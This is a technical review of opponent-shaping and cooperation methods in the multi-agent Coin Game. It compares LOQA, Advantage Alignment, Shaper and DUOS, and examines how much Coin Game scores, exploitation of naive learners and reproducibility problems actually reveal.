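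Aghajohari and colleagues trained each agent against itself and earlier versions of itself, then tested 10 trained agents on a 3×3 board in games of 50 steps. LOQA agents averaged about 0.3 points per step with each other, compared with 0.35 for two agents that always cooperated. Against an agent that always defected, LOQA agents averaged −0.05 and POLA agents −0.03, so LOQA was slightly easier to exploit. However, LOQA took much less time to train. The main text reports 2 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 8 for POLA, while the appendix reports only 15 minutes for LOQA.

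The difference was larger on bigger boards, where a player needs more steps to retaliate and is less likely to discover retaliation by chance. Aghajohari and colleagues set a threshold for an agent's performance against both a copy of itself and a player that always defects, adjusted for the distance to the coins. All three LOQA runs met the threshold on every board up to 6×6, and two of three met it on a 7×7 board. No POLA or M-FOS run met it on any board larger than 3×3.

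Tuning may explain some of this difference, since POLA and M-FOS kept their published settings on every board while LOQA used larger batches than in the main 3×3 test. The threshold is also low, requiring only 0.1 points per step on a 3×3 board when an agent plays a copy of itself, less than a third of what two unconditional cooperators earn.

### Advantage Alignment: shaping as a single added term

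Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, started from LOQA's assumption and reduced shaping to a change in the advantage that an ordinary learning algorithm uses. At step t, the agent replaces its own advantage A₁(t) with

A*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ × [Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k)] × A₂(t).

The sum runs over all earlier steps k, and A₂(t) is blue's advantage at the current step. The discount factor γ gives less weight to older steps, and β sets the strength of shaping. The formula multiplies red's past advantages by blue's current one because red can make blue's helpful moves more valuable to blue only by treating blue well afterwards.

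The added term makes red more likely to repeat its current move when both factors in the product have the same sign, and less likely when their signs differ.

| Red's past advantages | Red's current move | Effect of the added term |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Helps blue | More likely |
| Positive | Hurts blue | Less likely |
| Negative | Helps blue | Less likely |
| Negative | Hurts blue | More likely |

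For example, if blue has been stealing red coins, red's past advantages are negative. When red takes a blue coin, blue's advantage is also negative, so the product is positive and red becomes more likely to retaliate. The sum acts much like amTFT's debit but is a cruder record of the other player's conduct, because red's advantages also reflect red's own moves, including its own thefts.

Duque and colleagues proved that LOLA's update has a similar form under certain assumptions, and that LOQA's differs only by a scaling factor. They also proved that the added term is zero at a Nash equilibrium, so it does not disrupt cooperation that is already stable. For the same reason, it cannot move two players out of mutual defection once they have fully settled into it.

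The Advantage Alignment paper reports tests on a 3×3 board in games of 16 steps, and gives the loss from a theft as 3 points instead of the usual 2. In a comparison using 10 trained agents of each kind, Advantage Alignment performed similarly to LOQA. Its agents cooperated with each other and with unconditional cooperators, and a constant defector could not exploit them. Training took 30 minutes on one GPU.

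The Coin Game result therefore matches LOQA's. The method's main advantage is that its formula is simple enough to use in larger games. Duque and colleagues applied it to a seven-player game about overharvesting apples, and *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version for any number of players, which adds up the other players' advantages.

### What the agent must know about the other player

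Successive methods required less information about the other player, but still required some. Lee and colleagues compare these requirements when they introduce DUOS, a 2026 method that needs information about other players only in a preliminary training phase.

| Method | What the agent uses while learning |
|---|---|
| LOLA | The other player's network weights or a fitted model, its rewards, and an assumption about how it learns |
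| POLA | The same |
| M-FOS (in the Coin Game) | The state of the board and both players' rewards |
| LOQA | Estimates of what each move is worth to the other player |
| Advantage Alignment | Estimates of the other player's advantages |

Knowing the rewards is a mild requirement in the Coin Game, because anyone who knows the rules can work out both players' points by watching the board. The requirement would be stronger in a game where players value the same outcome differently and keep those values private.

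### Changing the rewards instead

These methods all leave the game's payoffs unchanged, but a designer can also encourage cooperation by changing them. In *D3C*, Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2022) let agents learn to mix their rewards with those of others while keeping the total constant. Each agent starts with only its own reward, keeps the current mixture while its results improve, and changes it when they get worse. Under the original Coin Game payoffs, a player who puts weight w on the other's points and 1 − w on its own gets 1 − 3w for stealing a coin, so stealing lowers its reward once w exceeds one third. Ivanov and colleagues instead added a principal, an outside party that learns to pay players based on their actions, aiming for the highest total reward with the smallest payments. They tested this on a 7×7 board with their milder payoffs, where a payment of just over 0.2 points makes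 it worthwhile to leave a coin of the wrong colour. The original game would require just over 1 point. For the same total subsidy, the learned payments produced a significantly higher total reward than a simpler hand-written scheme. An agent can use opponent shaping without anyone else's consent, but reward mixing requires players to accept altered rewards, and a principal's payments require someone willing to fund them.

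## What a Coin Game score does and does not measure

A high score or a high own-colour share in the Coin Game may not mean that an agent has learned to reciprocate. Akbir Khan and colleagues give several reasons for doubt in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*. They know the game well, since the group includes Jakob Foerster, who led the work on LOLA, and Chris Lu, who led the work on M-FOS. They trained several agents to steer a naive learner in the two-coin version on a 3×3 board, then measured what each agent and a new learner earned per episode once scores had settled.

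| Agent facing a naive learner | Agent's score | Learner's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Shepherd | 5.44 | −4.17 | 1.27 |
| Shaper | 4.63 | −3.35 | 1.28 |
| M-FOS, trained with evolution strategies | 3.13 | 2.27 | 5.40 |
| M-FOS, trained with PPO | 0.94 | −0.23 | 0.71 |
| Naive learner, already trained and then frozen | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.40 |
| Naive learner, also starting from scratch | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

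Shaper is a single network with memory of both the current episode and earlier ones, so it can track how the learner is changing. The Good Shepherd, a 2022 method, has no memory. It chooses each move from the current board alone and keeps the same policy while the learner adapts. Both train with evolution strategies, which try many random changes to a network and move towards the ones that score best. Two perfect cooperators would earn about 10 points each in a 16-step episode, so none of these pairs came close to full cooperation.

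### The board can reveal past behaviour

The Good Shepherd scored at least as well as Shaper, although it cannot remember a theft and so should not be able to retaliate for one. Khan and colleagues explain that the board sometimes shows what the players have just done. Suppose red and blue are on the same square as a red coin. Players collect any coin on the square they move to, so this coin must have appeared after they arrived. Both players must have just collected a red coin there and its replacement landed on the same square, which means blue has just taken a coin of red's colour.

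The only innocent explanation is that the pieces started the episode on the same square. The paper gives the probability of this as 0.12%, which is too low. On a 3×3 board, both players and both coins start together with probability 1/729, or 0.14%, but the signal requires only one coin. The probability that both players start on the same square as a given coin is 1/81, or 1.23%, so the printed figure may have a misplaced decimal point. For either coin, the probability is 2.3%. The argument still holds, because this can happen only on the first board of an episode.

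A bigger weakness is that the signal is rare. A replacement coin lands under the two players after only one in nine shared pickups, and a theft that the owner doesn't contest gives no equally clear signal. This seems too little to support a policy of retaliation. The agent in The Good Shepherd may also have used the other player's position, or found a fixed pattern of play to which learners adapt badly. The paper does not test the agent with the signal removed, so the signal's contribution is unknown.

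Lerer and Peysakhovich's claim that players need memory to maintain cooperation in Coins is nearly true under their own rules, although The Good Shepherd's score seems to contradict it. Under those rules, a coin reappears immediately on the square of the last pickup only 0.4% of the time (0.1 × 1/25), compared with 11% in the two-coin version. The original game also draws the new coin's colour at random, while in the two-coin version the replacement has the same colour as the coin just taken, which identifies the victim. The two-coin version's respawn rule and smaller board therefore account for almost all of the leak.

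Part of the disagreement remains because the two claims are about different achievements. Lerer and Peysakhovich meant that two players without memory could not keep cooperating. The agent in The Good Shepherd exploited its learner instead of cooperating with it, which requires less memory because the learner itself carries the effects of one episode into the next. Its score shows that an agent without memory can do well against a learner in this version, but not that two such agents could sustain cooperation.

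### A skilled player can prevent a beginner from learning

Agents such as Shaper meet many new learners during training. Late in training, they are skilled at fetching coins, while each new learner still moves at random. Khan and colleagues found that a skilled agent could hold back a beginner just by taking the coins first. The beginner then collects too few coins to learn by trial and error, and the skilled agent gets a high score without steering the beginner towards any particular behaviour.

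Lerer and Peysakhovich had seen a milder form of this on the original 5×5 board. A new selfish agent trained against a fixed defector eventually learned to take every coin, but much more slowly than against other partners, because the defector was so quick.

Khan and colleagues propose that, before testing a shaping method, researchers train a beginner against a naive learner that has already finished training. If the beginner learns to collect about as many coins as its opponent, the game gives it enough opportunity to learn. Beginners struggled when they saw the board from a fixed viewpoint, but they learned to collect coins at roughly their opponents' rate after Khan and colleagues centred each player's view on its own position. The new view probably helps because the board wraps around, so a coin one square to the left looks the same from all nine squares and the network has to learn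 only one response to it.

The results in the table come from this improved set-up. Two comparisons suggest that Shaper did more than crowd out its partner. A trained naive learner that was merely good at fetching coins earned 0.70, compared with Shaper's 4.63. Khan and colleagues also let the learners continue for 5,000 episodes. Shaper's average rose to 5.21 and its learner's fell to −4.84, whereas a beginner that only needed more time should have caught up. M-FOS's original score of 44.26 against a naive learner predates the check, so part of it may have come from holding the learner back.

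### A high score can come from exploitation

Shaper scored higher than the M-FOS variant trained with evolution strategies, 4.63 points per episode to 3.13. But the learner paired with Shaper lost 3.35 points per episode, while the learner paired with the M-FOS variant gained 2.27. In total, the M-FOS pair earned more than four times as much as the Shaper pair.

Shaper's choice of coins is also far from cooperative. When neither player had yet collected anything, Shaper took a coin of its own colour only 15% of the time. This rose to 25% if the learner had first taken a coin of its own colour. A player who ignored colour would take its own about 50% of the time, so Shaper was favouring the learner's coins. Shaper's rate also settled at 25% when the learner was cooperating and Shaper was not. Khan and colleagues interpret this occasional cooperation as a reward that probably kept the learner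 from turning to defection.

The size of the gap between the methods is uncertain. The paper's appendix gives median scores of 3.46 for Shaper and −1.73 for its learner, and 3.19 for the M-FOS variant and 3.28 for its learner. Shaper's median is 1.17 below its reported mean, but the reported standard deviation is 0.66, and a median cannot be more than one standard deviation from the mean of the same data. Either the tables of means and medians come from different runs or one of them contains an error. In both tables, the learner scores far higher with the M-FOS variant than with Shaper.

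The own-colour share avoids some of these difficulties, because stealing lowers it. But it cannot distinguish reciprocity from unconditional cooperation. Two tit-for-tat players who begin by cooperating take only their own coins, as do two players who always cooperate. Both pairs have a share of 100%, and because nobody steals, the share does not show how any of the players would respond to a theft.

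Researchers can separate the two by choosing which opponents an agent plays. Aghajohari and colleagues did this when they set a threshold for LOQA that requires an agent to do well both with a copy of itself and against an opponent that always defects.

| Policy | With a copy of itself | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | Fails | Passes |
| Always cooperate | Passes | Fails |
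| Reciprocate | Passes | Passes |

In the original tournament, unconditional cooperators and amTFT agents did almost equally well when paired with copies of themselves, but the cooperators lost far more to a defector.

An opportunist could still pass both tests by cooperating with its equals, defecting against defectors and exploiting everyone else. Pairing it with a constant cooperator would reveal the exploitation, since a tit-for-tat agent would leave the cooperator's coins alone. Pairing it with a naive learner would also reveal this, as long as the researchers report both players' scores.

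### Results are hard to compare and reproduce

Different versions of the game score on different scales. In the single-coin version that Aghajohari and colleagues used, two unconditional cooperators earned 0.35 points each per step, while in the two-coin version the maximum is about 0.69. A score of 0.3 is therefore close to the full-cooperation score in the first version but less than half the maximum in the second.

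Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by entering five agents in one tournament, using the two-coin version on a 3×3 board. The agents were Shaper, M-FOS, a naive learner trained with PPO, Lee and colleagues' own DUOS, and Reciprocator, a 2024 method that shapes the other player through rewards tied to that player's returns. Each match lasted 16 episodes.

| Entrant | Points per step against the other four | Rank | Rank in self-play |
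|---|---|---|---|
| Shaper | 0.334 | 1 | 5 |
| M-FOS | 0.194 | 2 | 4 |
| DUOS | 0.048 | 3 | 1 |
| Naive learner (PPO) | −0.289 | 4 | 3 |
| Reciprocator | −0.559 | 5 | 2 |

The two rankings are almost opposite, and neither reflects much cooperation. In nine of the ten pairings, the players' scores added up to less than zero, so those pairs would have done better by standing still. DUOS came first in self-play with about 0.014 points per step, some 2% of the cooperative maximum. The published figures imply that two copies of Shaper lost about 0.2 points each per step. That is worse than collecting coins regardless of colour, which averages zero, and is consistent with Shaper's earlier preference for its partner's coins.

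Shaper had trained only against naive learners, which helps to explain this. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation Through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Agents that trained with naive learners learned to extort them, and two such agents became cooperative only when they later trained against each other. A score against naive learners is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will act towards agents like itself.

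DUOS shows how much of a score can come from ordinary learning. Its designers did not write the rule by which the agent updates its policy, but trained a second network to produce one. In the Coin Game, this network sorts the steps of an episode into nine scenarios, according to whether each player's last coin was its own, the other's or none. It gives each scenario c a multiplier α(c) between −1 and 1, and the agent then updates its policy in the direction

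Σ α(c) × A × ∇ log π(a | o, c).

The sum runs over the steps of the episode, A is the agent's advantage, and the gradient term points in the direction that makes its action a more likely on board o. With a multiplier of 1 everywhere, this is REINFORCE, one of the oldest policy-gradient methods. A negative multiplier would make the agent avoid moves that had worked well, which could be useful for signaling to the other player.

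The trained multipliers were all between 0.99 and 1.00, so DUOS became an ordinary learner in the Coin Game. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the form of the rule, which can only rescale each update. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, where DUOS can change its policy more freely, it led a naive learner to cooperate in 93% of rounds while cooperating in only 16% itself. In the Coin Game, DUOS still finished 0.34 points per step ahead of the PPO learner, a wider gap than the 0.29 between DUOS and Shaper. The score gap between two learners that don't try to shape anyone can therefore be larger than the gap between a shaper and a non-shaper.

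Before the tournament, Lee and colleagues also checked whether they could reproduce earlier results. These checks had mixed outcomes in the Coin Game:

- **M-FOS** was stronger than published when it played a naive learner. The original code gave it 70.89 points and the learner −75.00, compared with 44.26 and −24.62 in the M-FOS paper. Its cooperation in self-play was less reliable. The published score was 20.56, but three new runs gave 22.42, 14.44 and 8.74, and only the first reached the required 15.4.
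- **Reciprocator** appeared to pass, since naive learners that faced it took their own colour 61.7% of the time, against a bar of 52% for each run. But in one of two control runs, a pair of naive learners without any Reciprocator reached 53.1%. Lee and colleagues therefore treat the check as uninformative. They add that Reciprocator needs about 25 episodes to have an effect, more than the tournament allowed.
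- **Shaper** had no target to meet in this game, so its first place rests on an unchecked reproduction. Its paper and its released settings also give different learning rates, 0.01 and 0.1.

Lee and colleagues left out LOQA and Advantage Alignment because they could not reproduce the methods' results in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. They did not test either method in the Coin Game, so the failed reproduction is not evidence against the methods' scores there.

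### Games that could replace it

Khan and colleagues conclude that the Coin Game is unsuitable for studying cooperation that unfolds over many moves, and they use a family of games called "in the Matrix" instead. Two players walk around an 8×8 grid, see only part of it, and collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins. When one player hits the other with a beam, the two play a round of a matrix game, and the coins each player carries determine how likely that player is to cooperate. A player with one cooperate coin and three defect coins cooperates with probability 25%. The players then see each other's coins for five steps before they start again from new positions.

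Memory makes a difference in these games. The table gives the agent's score first and the naive learner's second.

| Game | Shaper | Good Shepherd |
|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 4.63, −3.35 | 5.44, −4.17 |
| Prisoner's dilemma in the Matrix | 22.44, 21.49 | 16.16, 24.35 |
| Matching pennies in the Matrix | 0.14, −0.14 | 0.00, 0.00 |

In the prisoner's dilemma version, Shaper and the Good Shepherd both did far better than a pair of naive learners, who earned 5.56 each. Shaper earned 6 points more than the Good Shepherd, though the two pairs' totals differed by only 8%. When each agent played a copy of itself, Shaper scored 16.48 and the Good Shepherd scored zero. In matching pennies, one player wins if the choices match and the other wins if they differ, so a learner can adapt to any fixed habit. The Good Shepherd gained nothing there, and Shaper gained a small advantage.

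Khan and colleagues found signs that in these games, as in the Coin Game, agents could do without memory if the coins always appeared in the same places, so they randomised the positions. They also had to simplify the original games, which come from Melting Pot, a large suite of multi-agent games that includes a version of Coins. Melting Pot's prisoner's dilemma has a 23×15 grid with walls, but they used an 8×8 grid, the largest they could manage.

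Meulemans and colleagues adapted another Melting Pot game, in which apples grow faster if someone cleans a polluted river. In their two-player version, researchers can observe more than the score, including how evenly the players share the cleaning and how often they freeze each other with a beam. But naive learners would have learned too slowly from scratch, so they needed a different starting point.

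The Coin Game's main advantage over these games is that training an agent takes far less compute. Khan and colleagues needed about five days on eight graphics processors to train one agent for the prisoner's dilemma in the Matrix, whereas a LOQA agent learns the Coin Game on a single processor in two hours or less. This makes it practical to repeat training many times and to test each agent against several kinds of opponent. The Coin Game is also easy to interpret, because anyone can work out what full cooperation would earn, count the thefts, and see from a single board position that blue has just taken red's coin.
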